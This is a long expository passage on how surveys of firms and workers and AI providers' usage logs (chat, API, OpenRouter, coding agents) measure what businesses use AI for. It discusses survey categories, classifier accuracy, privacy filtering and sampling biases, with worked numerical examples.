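In the European Union, 35% of firms that use AI use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organizing business processes, 23% for accounting and controlling, and 21% for production, according to the St. Louis Fed's account of the Eurostat data. Firms can name several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Statistik Austria's *IKT Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* reports higher shares in Austria, with 45% for marketing and sales, 38% for business processes, and 25% for production.

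Marketing ranks first in both Europe and the United States, but the rest of the two rankings can't be matched because the categories differ. "Strategy and business development", second in the United States, is not a separate category in these European answers. Austria's production category includes service processes, while the American survey lists producing goods and providing services separately. The gap between 52% and 35% for marketing is therefore poor evidence that American firms are more inclined to use AI for marketing.

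Changing a survey's list of purposes can also make a use appear in the results or disappear from them. An older version of Eurostat's list, which AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)* reproduces, had seven purposes, including human resources or recruiting but not accounting. A firm that used AI for accounting, which now ranks third, had to choose something like "management of enterprises" or leave the use out.

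Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, reports that 7.8% of enterprises used AI for business administration in 2025 and 5.4% for marketing or sales. These figures look much smaller than the Austrian ones because they are shares of all enterprises, not just those using AI. The difference in order is real, though, because changing the base would not put marketing ahead.

Even accurate figures on what firms use AI for can go out of date quickly. The share of German firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). At least about three in ten of the 2026 users had therefore not been using AI a year earlier, and they may not use it for the same things as earlier users.

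The purposes Eurostat lists are mostly business functions. A firm that ticks marketing may want cheaper advertisements or more customers, so researchers can only guess its objective from that answer. Surveys of firms' motives for adopting AI are better suited to measuring objectives than the American and European questions, which Castellacci suggests researchers could use for this.

### Asking the workers

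Bick and colleagues' survey of workers is more detailed than any firm survey. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important activities from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. Workers selected the activities they performed, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. The answers give an adoption rate among people who do a given task, which neither the Census nor the Eurostat figures provide.

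Use was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in manual work and work that involves direct contact with people or equipment. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. Workers doing very similar jobs therefore differ a good deal in whether they use AI. A firm's survey answer doesn't show this variation, because a firm where one analyst in ten uses AI gives the same answer as a firm where all ten do.

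The survey's results also depend on the answer list. When earlier waves listed basic activities, writing was the most common use of generative AI. The O*NET lists classify much of that writing by its purpose, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents, and the ten most common tasks account for only 22% of use. The Census Bureau's 85% for writing comes from a list of basic activities, so it shows what workers do with the software but gives little information about what the documents are for.

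The O*NET method has gaps of its own. Workers cannot report using AI for an eleventh activity, and the questions cover only generative AI.

Some researchers strengthen worker surveys by linking them to official records. Bick and colleagues describe a representative 2024 survey of German workers that Lindenlaub and colleagues linked to administrative data. It found that predictions of which occupations AI could affect were only moderately good at identifying where workers used it. Linking can supply reliable facts about people's jobs, but employment records don't show what workers used AI for, so researchers still have to rely on workers' own accounts.

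### Ticks, hours and hidden systems

Surveys that have firms tick boxes for their uses of AI don't measure how much they use it for each one. Suppose that 50 firms use AI in marketing for two hours a week each, and ten use it in production for 40 hours each. Five times as many firms would report using it in marketing, even though production accounted for four times as many hours. Coding may be a real example. Only 13% of firms with generative AI users named it, yet Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent Codex produced most of the text generated for the company's business customers.

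The Bureau also asks respondents to cover all of a company's domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions. The owner of a ten-person firm can probably do that from memory, but one person at a company with 10,000 workers is unlikely to know what 15 functions did over six months. Large firms have the most uses to report, which makes it even less likely that one person knows them all.

Predictive AI is especially easy to overlook because it often comes inside products sold as something else, such as inventory software that forecasts demand or a payment service that screens for fraud. Even firms that recognize their AI often buy it ready-made. In 2021, 53% of AI-using firms in the EU had bought commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). Firms would naturally use such software in distribution, production and sourcing, so the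 low rank of these functions in the American results may partly reflect AI that firms didn't recognize. It may also reflect the many firms that have no such operations, and the two explanations can't be separated using the published shares.

The U.S. Census Bureau's latest questions make predictive uses harder to identify. Its earlier question, in *Proposed Supplement Questions*, listed technologies and applications together, including recommendation systems, decision management systems and biometrics. According to the Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), it replaced that question to make the concepts clearer and the answers better. The new grid is easier to understand, but lenders that score borrowers with AI and lenders that clean up spreadsheets with a chatbot can now both select "finance and accounting". The detailed task list covers only generative AI.

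A survey by ZEW, a German research institute, has a list that separates these uses better. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reproduces it.

| Survey question | What respondents choose from | Entries that would bring out predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census, earlier list | 18 technologies and applications | Recommendation and decision management systems, among others |
| Census, 2025–26 functions | 15 business functions | None |
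| Census, 2025–26 worker tasks | Nine uses of generative AI | None |
| Eurostat, older purposes | Seven purposes | None, though a separate list of technologies includes machine learning |
| ZEW | Five kinds of application | Machine learning for data analysis and forecasting |

Predictive AI is common enough that surveys should ask about it directly. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of firms in the four-country executive survey used AI, but 41% used language models to generate text. About four in ten adopters therefore did not report text generation, the use that dominates the Census Bureau's task list.

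Surveys of workers also miss some AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of European workers, notes that asking workers captures only the AI they notice, not AI in back-end processes. Its adoption rates still correlate closely with those from European firm surveys (0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country). This is good evidence that both kinds of survey find AI in the same industries and countries, but both would miss a fraud filter that neither the manager nor the clerk knows about.

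## Usage logs from workplace chat assistants

A provider's usage log contains the messages employees sent, including ones that a manager answering a survey may not know about or remember. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published figures from their logs on how people use their chat assistants at work. These figures are more detailed than most surveys, but each covers only one company's product, and all of them rely on software to sort conversations into categories.

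### From conversations to task shares

An employee of the invented lender might ask the writing assistant to soften a letter to a borrower who has missed a payment, and then ask whether the late fee in it is legal. To estimate each task's share of millions of such exchanges, a provider has to draw a sample, label it, remove anything that identifies people or customers, and add up the labels.

The samples often cover short periods. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It used 175,274 user prompts from one week in February 2026 to determine what users wanted, and 105,000 conversations from about the same week to identify work activities. One week can be unrepresentative. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026)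 found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. Anthropic used to sample seven days at a time and now samples continuously.

The labels often come from O*NET, but its list of nearly 20,000 tasks is too long for a model to process at once. The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), therefore arranged the tasks in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. Claude first checked whether a conversation might involve an occupational task, then chose the best group at each level until it reached a single task. About 23% of the conversations that passed this first check had nothing to do with the user's work. For example, a request for a personal diet plan could count as a dietitian's task.

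Microsoft used a method that Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues developed in *Working with AI* (2025) using conversations with an earlier consumer chatbot. It sorts conversations into O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as editing written materials, which are common to many occupations. A model describes what the user is trying to do, a second program ranks the activities by similarity to that description, and a model marks which of the closest 20 fit. If a conversation fits k activities, each gets a count of 1/k, so the lender's exchange might count half as editing and half as legal research.

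Microsoft labels users' goals and Copilot's activity separately, with some odd results. "Provide information to guests, clients, or customers" makes up 9% of Copilot's activity but 1% of users' goals, presumably because the classifier treats the employee asking the question as Copilot's customer.

OpenAI's classifier gives every message one of 60 labels. The lender's first message would be labeled as some kind of writing and its second as legal advice. In its separate analysis of users' intentions, Microsoft labels one randomly chosen prompt per conversation. A conversation with 30 messages therefore has 30 times the weight of a one-message conversation in OpenAI's figures, but the same weight in Microsoft's.

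*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic uses to remove private information. Claude summarizes each conversation without private details, and software groups similar summaries. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then describes each remaining group, and a last check deletes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Microsoft ran its classifiers where no employee could read the messages, and released only totals that covered at least five users at five customers.

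Minimum group sizes protect privacy and reduce noise, but they also remove rare uses. Handa and colleagues dropped tasks with fewer than five accounts or 15 conversations. Counts and colleagues dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total, to guard against false detections. They sampled 105,000 conversations, each of which should count once, but their totals for user goals add up to 70,068. About a third of the conversations therefore contributed nothing, because they fitted no work activity or the activity was too rare. If a few managers had asked Copilot which employees to dismiss, that use would probably have been dropped.

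### How accurate the labels are

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the label acceptable for 95.3% at the broadest level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for individual tasks. These rates probably overstate the labels' accuracy, because reviewers who see the model's label will often accept it even when they would have chosen a different one. The conversations also came from users who had sent in feedback, so they may differ from ordinary ones.

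*How are AI agents used?* (2026) criticizes checks of this kind and reports a blind one, in which fourteen people assigned software tools for AI agents to O*NET's broadest task groups without seeing the model's choices. They agreed with the model on 74% of individual tools and 78% of servers, which are bundles of tools.

Some agreement happens by chance, especially when a few categories are very common. Cohen's kappa and its relatives adjust for this:

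κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.57 for the tools and 0.32 for the servers, even though raw agreement was higher for the servers. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two-thirds of the servers. Because these numbers come from labels of tools and servers rather than conversations, they are only a rough guide to the accuracy of chat labels.

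Tomlinson and colleagues tested their labeling on 195 actual conversations. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but only because most of the 332 activities obviously don't apply to any given conversation. The low kappa between people suggests that part of the problem lies in O*NET, whose activities overlap. Counts and colleagues refer readers to this test for validation, but they replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and used a smaller model to rank the activities. The test therefore does not establish how accurate their labels are.

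Clio did better on a different test, putting 94% of 19,476 artificial transcripts into the right broad category. However, transcripts that a model writes to fit a topic are probably easier to sort than real ones. OpenAI compared its task classifier with an internal set of conversations labeled by people and models, but Chatterji and colleagues give no accuracy figure.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the share of a rare task. Suppose 4% of messages are really about legal work. The classifier recognizes 80% of them (r) and wrongly labels 3% of all other messages as legal (f). The share it reports is

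o = s × r + (1 − s) × f = 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.1%

The estimated share of legal messages is 1.5 times the true share, even though the classifier is right about whether a message is legal 96% of the time. Nearly half of the messages labeled "legal" are about something else. Errors like these overstate the share of rare tasks and understate the share of common ones. With the same error rates, a task that made up 40% of messages would appear to make up 34%.

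Classification errors also make groups look more alike. If legal work is 4% of messages in one industry and 8% in another, the measured shares are 6.1% and 9.2%, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1.5. This may be one reason why OpenAI's message shares look so similar across industries.

The share of users who do a task at least once a week is even more sensitive to false labels, because each message is another chance for a mistake. Someone who sends 20 messages a week and never asks a legal question has a 46% chance of being counted as a legal user if the false-label rate is 3%, and an 18% chance if it is 1%, assuming the errors are independent. Such errors would make a task appear to have many users who each send few messages about it, which is the pattern Chatterji and colleagues found for legal, tax and market research tasks. Some of that reach is surely real, but they don't publish the error rates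 that would show how much. With those rates for each task, readers could calculate the true share as (o − f) / (r − f), where o is the observed share, f is the false-label rate and r is the share of real cases labeled correctly.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji and colleagues' August 2026 study follows organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. Its figures on workers describe each organization six months after it adopted the product and cover 1,764 organizations and about 17.4 million messages. Of these, 973 organizations and 8.7 million messages have task labels.

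The task sample is smaller mainly because the classifier's labels begin on October 30, 2025. To be included, an organization had to reach its 26th week between then and the end of March 2026, so the task figures cover only customers that bought the product between about May and September 2025. Organizations that signed up in 2024 are excluded, although they have had the most time to find uses for it.

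More than half of weekly users used ChatGPT to write documentation or other technical text, and nearly half used it for what the study calls technical digital work, which also accounts for a large share of messages. Large shares of users also drafted messages, got overviews of a topic, looked up facts, did research, planned, analyzed data, or worked on sales and marketing with it. An earlier OpenAI report on customers' first 90 days used different categories and found that writing, research, programming and analysis made up most messages.

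The study's categories limit what it can show about firms. "Technical digital" is listed under how-to guidance, while coding has four categories of its own, so help with a spreadsheet formula may well count as technical digital. The list includes recipes, beauty and spirituality but has no category for recruitment, purchasing or customer service. A reply to an angry customer would probably be classified as "private personal message". The categories therefore don't correspond to the Census Bureau's 15 business functions, and neither source can be used to check the other on where in the firm AI is used.

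Use was spread widely across jobs. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff were about 11% of weekly users; executives, founders and partners 9%; finance and marketing staff about 5% each; and sales staff 4%. Most groups used the assistants a lot for writing, and also for tasks specific to their jobs, such as debugging for engineers and tax questions for finance staff. Executives were relatively more likely to ask for topic overviews, facts, and legal or financial information.

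Managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users, professionals without a senior title 15%, senior professionals 14%, executives 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. The classifier could not assign a seniority level to the remaining users, roughly 30%, because some had no job title on record and others had titles, such as "contractor", that don't indicate rank.

Early-career users sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average active user at the same firm. This group includes students, so the finding doesn't necessarily show that junior employees rely on AI more than their bosses do. OpenAI's title classifier has a class for students, trainees and interns, and 61% of the users in it have the job title "Student". That figure covers all the titles OpenAI classified, and the mix in the study may differ, so it is unclear how much students affect the result. The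 classifier also put some assistant professors in this class.

#### Which firms buy it, and how fast use grows

The study also compares 417 US public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 that did not. The typical adopter is far larger and richer:

| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million |
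| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and the gap was 7.2 points when the researchers ranked companies within their own industry. Companies that had built up more research and administrative spending per employee by 2021 were also more likely to adopt. Chatterji and colleagues do not treat these relationships as causal.

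The 6.9-point difference does not measure the gap in actual adoption rates, because OpenAI included only a random sample of its public-company customers to protect commercially sensitive information. The study does not state what fraction it sampled. If it sampled half, the true gap would be about twice as large. The medians should be about the same in the sample as among all adopters, because the sample is random.

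Customers' total output tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, they grew about fourfold, so existing customers accounted for about half of the total growth and new customers for the rest. Longer answers would raise the total even if employees asked no more questions. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that the cause was something that affected all of them, such as a change in the product, rather than firms gradually learning to use it. When volume grows this fast, a task mix measured at six months may soon be out of date.

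### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike OpenAI's sample, Microsoft's includes free users as well as paying ones. It excludes schools, universities, and customers whose data Microsoft must keep within the European Union. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82–89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% in an earlier OpenAI study of ChatGPT.

Requests for information and requests to improve existing text account for almost 60% of prompts. Editing alone is nearly a quarter, and general questions are about a tenth. Programming, analysis and the creation of new content together make up about 20%, while data analysis, including work in Excel, is 1.5%. When prompts are classified by O*NET activity, editing written material is 22% of what users try to do.

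The differences between occupations are large:

| Occupational group | Improving text | Seeking information | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development and IT | 17% | 37% | 20% |
| Engineering and architecture | 19% | 39% | 10% |
| Legal and compliance | 32% | 35% | 1% |
| Marketing and advertising | 35% | 26% | 2% |
| Real estate and property management | 38% | 30% | 0% |

In a separate sample from June to September 2025, the share of information requests fell from 38% to 33%, while the share of text improvement rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues suggest that users are moving away from treating the assistant as a search engine, but they caution that 114 days is a short period. The shares may also have changed because people searched as much as before and used Copilot more for other tasks, or because new customers use it differently.

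Copilot's location inside office software affects the results in two ways. The study covers only chat, so it leaves out clicks on the button that summarizes an email thread in Outlook, which probably helps explain why summarizing makes up only about 4% of prompts in most occupations. Copilot can also search a company's own files and emails, and about a third of its information requests are specific to the company. When Counts and colleagues matched their categories to OpenAI's, ChatGPT's work users asked for relatively more practical guidance and Copilot users for more information. Technical help was 14% on Copilot and 10% on ChatGPT. That four-point gap could come from the matching, which the researchers did by hand, but the difference in information requests is clearly explained by what the products can do.

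### Claude

The chat figures in Anthropic's June 2026 index cover conversations with Claude and with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. A classifier identifies what each conversation produced, from a list of more than 30 outputs. Explanations are the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

Personal use, which has nothing to do with firms, made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. The index separates it from work and coursework with a label introduced in the January edition (Anthropic, 2026). Among work conversations, documents and reports are the most common category at 20%, ahead of explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses or summaries (6%).

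This label identifies the purpose of a conversation but not the employer, so a freelancer's invoice and a bank's credit memo both count as work. The original Clio study excluded business customers, and the first Economic Index paper used only free and individual paid accounts. The index is therefore better evidence of what people do for work with Claude than of what firms have set it up to do. It also infers occupations from tasks, so a manager who asks for a program is counted as a programmer. Anthropic's survey of Claude users suggests this happens often.

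The index is also the main source for claims about automation and augmentation in chat. Handa and colleagues classified 43% of conversations from December 2024 as automation and 57% as augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little involvement, or keeps passing back errors or other feedback for Claude to act on. It counts as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, learns something, or asks Claude to check their own work.

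Feedback and refinement are hard to tell apart. The June 2026 edition gives asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual as an example of automation, while the 2025 paper gives asking for a marketing strategy and then for concrete metrics as an example of augmentation. A person might reasonably put both in the same class. Handa and colleagues found that 90.7% of a hand-checked sample had the best label, but the reviewers applied the same definitions. The researchers also note that users may edit Claude's text after copying it elsewhere, so the true share of augmentation may be higher.

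The three studies label different things, which is why their leading uses do not line up:

| Source | What gets a label | Type of label | Leading use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Every message | Task | Documentation and technical writing, by more than half of weekly users |
| Counts and colleagues | One prompt per conversation | User's intention | Editing text, nearly a quarter of prompts |
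| Anthropic | Whole conversation | Output | Documents and reports, 20% of work conversations |

All three nevertheless find that writing is the main use of chat assistants at work. They rely on different products, customers and classifiers, so the finding is unlikely to result from any one of these.

### Biases and the researchers' replies

Each log covers one vendor, and firms may use several. If a firm's lawyers use Copilot and its developers use Claude, neither log covers all of the firm's AI use. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their "non-adopters" may be using rival products or personal ChatGPT accounts. They removed known customers of other OpenAI products, and argue that if the remaining hidden users resemble adopters, the true differences between adopters and non-adopters are larger than the measured ones. This is a good argument for the comparison of companies, but it doesn't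 help with the mix of tasks, because no one knows what the hidden users do.

The ChatGPT Enterprise data exclude personal accounts and API use, so they miss unapproved use by staff and AI that firms have built into their own software. The second gap is probably more serious for measuring what firms use AI for. An employee with a personal account is likely to do much the same writing and research as a colleague with an official one, but software that calls a model automatically may do tasks that nobody would use a chat assistant for.

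Chatterji and colleagues keep users without a usable job title in the totals, so missing titles don't change the overall task mix. But if junior or temporary staff are less likely to have a usable title, the figures by seniority will overstate managers' share of use. The researchers say that title coverage varies between firms and that their results describe only the users they can observe.

The providers' main figures also weight messages or conversations equally, even though their importance varies widely. In Anthropic's data, a typical work conversation that builds an app uses about as many tokens as 15 typical explanations. Counting tokens instead would not solve this problem, since conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

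According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important for results.

To test whether heavy users distorted their results, Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations, and the mix of occupations barely changed. Counting accounts does not measure importance, however, because an account with one trivial question counts as much as one with a crucial question. Chatterji and colleagues caution that message volume is not a complete measure of economic importance.

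Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. OpenAI publishes token growth as an index, without absolute levels, and Microsoft publishes shares of use. Tamkin and colleagues say that providers face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public interest.

The people who analyze the data work for the companies that sell the products. Microsoft employees wrote the Copilot study. Three of the ChatGPT Enterprise study's five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two, professors at Columbia and Wharton, were paid contractors for the company. They disclose this, and nothing suggests that they altered any numbers. These ties are more likely to affect which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers.

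Counts and colleagues treat work that rarely appears in Copilot as a sign of where its use could grow. In banking, 140 of the 238 work activities, accounting for an estimated 37% of the industry's work, were absent from their data. Negotiating contracts was one of them. Its absence may mean that Copilot use could grow there, but it may also mean that bankers negotiate in person, use another product, or use Copilot for it too rarely to reach the 0.05% cutoff.

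Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that labs' analyses often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies, collected the data for them, and left the analysis to the groups. This gives outsiders a say in what to ask, but they still can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the provider's sampling and labels. Public collections of conversations are an alternative that anyone can check, but they contain more casual use and therefore reveal less about firms.

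## Usage logs from programming interfaces and software agents

Chat logs leave out the AI that firms build into their own software. That software reaches a model through an API, and the provider usually charges per token instead of selling a subscription per user. Suppose the invented lender writes a program that uses a language model to label every customer email, for example as "complaint" or "change of address", and then forwards the email to the right team. The program runs all night without any employee opening a chat window. Somebody at the lender designed, tested and budgeted for it, so it reflects a decision by the firm more clearly than a clerk's question to a chatbot does.

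API logs give a more direct view than chat logs of what firms build into their products and processes, at least with language models, but they are harder to interpret.

### What one record contains

Each record in Anthropic's API data is one prompt and the model's response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). A coding agent fixing one bug may send dozens of requests to read files, change a line and check test results, and each request becomes a separate record with its own label.

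The text of a request often doesn't show the firm's purpose. About 1.9% of the API traffic in that study involved processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. A request to rate a résumé against a job description looks the same whether a recruiter considers the rating alongside other opinions or a program rejects everyone below a cutoff.

The log also doesn't identify the end user. The account behind the résumé request may belong to a software company that sells a recruitment tool to 300 employers. The log then records one customer, although each of those employers has its own AI application.

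### Anthropic's API data

Appel, McCrory and colleagues randomly sampled one million August 2025 records from customers that made up about half of the API traffic Anthropic sells directly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with data from November 2025, as did Anthropic (2026) with data from one week of February 2026. All three editions used the O*NET labels that Anthropic also applies to chat.

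| Data from | Ten most common tasks, API | Ten most common tasks, chat | Computer and mathematical tasks, API | Computer and mathematical tasks, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 28% | 23% | 44% | 36% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 24% | 46% | 34% |
| February 2026 | 33% | 19% | about 50% | 30–35% |

The last row is partly an estimate. Anthropic reports that the share of API use going to computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% from August to February, which implies a share of about 50%. For chat, it reports a share of 35%, but also an 18% fall since August, which would imply about 30%.

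API use is more concentrated and more focused on software than chat use. The most common task in November, modifying software to correct errors, made up 10% of API records and 6% of chat conversations.

However, the concentration figures depend on how software divides up work. By February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for a large share of the API sample. It breaks jobs into small calls that the classifier labels as different tasks, so the ten most common tasks stayed at about a third of API traffic even as coding's share grew. If the classifier had labeled whole jobs, the top ten would probably have had a larger share.

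Outside software, several kinds of work in the API data look like business processes. In August 2025, 4.7% of traffic went to marketing, business and journalistic writing, and about 5% to developing and evaluating AI systems. Office and administrative tasks grew from 10% to 13% of traffic by November, which the January 2026 edition attributes to back-office work such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling. The shares of sales outreach (such as finding leads and drafting cold emails) and trading (such as monitoring markets and proposing investments) at least doubled in the three months to February. Education was 3.6% of API traffic in August, compared with 12.3% of chat.

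Coding may dominate partly because a firm's code usually sits in one repository and is easy to give to a model, while the information behind a sales strategy is spread across databases and employees' memories. Price seems to matter less. In the 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues found that computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were still far more common. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were used only 0.29% less. This comparison covers only tasks that customers already use Claude for, so it leaves out any that firms priced and then abandoned.

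### The OpenRouter marketplace

OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells API access to hundreds of models from different developers through one connection. It publishes data on what its customers use, which lets economists study API traffic without working for a model developer. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) was an early study using this data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended it and added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

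OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, including programming, translation and trivia. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) rebuilds OpenRouter's history from 437 archived copies of its web pages. It puts programming at half of the classified tokens and technology at a fifth.

Programming makes up about half of the total in both OpenRouter's and Anthropic's data, but the two shares aren't directly comparable because OpenRouter counts tokens and Anthropic counts records. If programming requests use more tokens than average, they make up less than half of OpenRouter's requests. Software is still the largest use in both sources.

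Data from many developers can also show how a single developer's log is biased. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers use models close to the most capable available for programming, and much weaker ones for role-play and translation. A company that sells only top models would therefore record a larger share of programming and a smaller share of translation than the market as a whole, even if all its labels were correct.

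The same study also found that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and that most of the others send over 90% of their traffic to one model. This suggests that the log of a firm's main supplier would cover most of the firm's API use. But Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the study period, so a firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear in Azure's data to use only one model.

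OpenRouter's customers are also a selected group, probably with more software developers and young companies than banks or hospitals, which tend to buy from their existing cloud supplier. OpenRouter names the applications that use each model, but only those whose developers agree to it in return for a 1% discount. Some of the API traffic comes from people typing into a chat window. OpenRouter's own chatroom, for example, accounts for 13.4 billion tokens in Fradkin's data.

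### Coding agents

Logs from agents such as Codex and Claude Code fall between chat and API logs, because a person starts the work and software carries out many steps. Johnston and colleagues label each request to Codex by the outcome the user asked for and ignore the tools the agent used. A request to fix a bug therefore counts once, however many steps it takes.

Codex users at firms outside OpenAI ask mostly for software work, including writing new code, understanding existing code, checking changes, and running and configuring systems. About two-thirds are mainly developers, judging by their requests. Staff in sales, marketing and recruiting use Codex largely to produce documents and similar material.

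The average engineer on a business or enterprise plan produces 26.8% of their tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT, but engineers as a group produce 88.3% of their tokens with Codex. The first figure counts every engineer equally, including the many who never use Codex, while heavy users dominate the second. For legal staff, the figures are 1.9% and 17.6%. The lower figure better describes how a typical lawyer works, and the higher one describes the legal department's AI text as a whole.

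Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. More than half of the sessions were mainly for writing or repairing code, and nearly a fifth consisted of operating software, according to company posts that appear in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Code shows growing value and broad user adoption*. These numbers cover all users of the product, including hobbyists.

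The product affects how much people delegate, even when the task is the same. In the latest edition of its index (June 2026), Anthropic reports that producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation, but one human prompt in the median Claude Code session. A classifier rated the model's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating the same kinds of output more fully, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Firms that moved the same work from chat to an agent would therefore appear to have changed how they use AI far more than what they use it for.

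### Requests, tokens, dollars and hours

Suppose the lender uses three language-model applications through an API in one month. It sorts 90,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each with a model that costs $1 per million tokens. Its coding agent sends 9,000 requests of 40,000 tokens each at an average of $2 per million. That price is low because much of each request repeats earlier text. Its lawyers' software sends 1,000 contracts of 50,000 tokens each to a model that costs $20 per million.

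| Use | Requests | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | 90,000 (90%) | 90 million (18%) | $90 (5%) |
| Coding | 9,000 (9%) | 360 million (72%) | $720 (40%) |
| Reviewing contracts | 1,000 (1%) | 50 million (10%) | $1,000 (55%) |

The lender's main use of AI is email when measured by requests, coding when measured by tokens, and contracts when measured by dollars. Counting finished jobs changes the ranking again. If the agent makes 60 requests to fix each bug, the 9,000 coding requests amount to 150 jobs, fewer than the 1,000 contracts.

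Real prices vary far more than in this example. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, lists a small open model at about five cents per million tokens and premium models at roughly $35, nearly 700 times as much. The price also depends on the kind of token. Providers generally charge most for the text a model generates, including its reasoning, less for the prompt, and least for prompt text stored from an earlier request.

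In Anthropic's August 2025 data, computer and mathematical tasks had about 4.4 times as many records as office and administrative tasks. Their responses were also about 45% longer, so the ratio was probably more than six when measured by text produced instead of records. This estimate is rough because the published average lengths give every task equal weight, however common it is.

Dollars are the best of these units for measuring value, because a firm that keeps paying $1,000 a month for contract review presumably thinks it is worth at least that much. But spending is only a lower limit on value, so the email program may save more money than the other two applications combined.

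Use of agents can also be measured in hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. An agent's hour isn't comparable to a person's, and a few people account for many of the hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. Both companies sell these agents, and OpenAI sets no limit on its staff's use, so the ratio of agent hours to employee hours is probably much lower at other firms.

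### What these logs leave out

| Log | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API data | Requests that customers send directly to Anthropic | Claude bought through cloud companies, other developers' models, and some of Anthropic's direct customers |
| OpenRouter | Requests that pass through one marketplace | Firms that buy from a developer or cloud company |
| Codex and Claude Code studies | Work that people hand to one company's agent | Rival agents and, in several of the figures, jobs that a script starts |

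Sales through cloud companies are a large gap in these logs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, and Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models. Large firms in regulated industries often already have contracts and security approvals with a cloud company, so they have good reason to buy AI there. A log of direct sales could easily underrepresent these firms and uses such as processing insurance claims or medical records.

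Firms can also run models on their own machines if the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These open models account for under 30% of tokens in OpenRouter's data, which include them only when an outside company hosts them for a fee. A hospital that runs one on its own servers to keep patient records private would not appear in any of these logs. The logs may therefore be least complete for some of the most sensitive uses.

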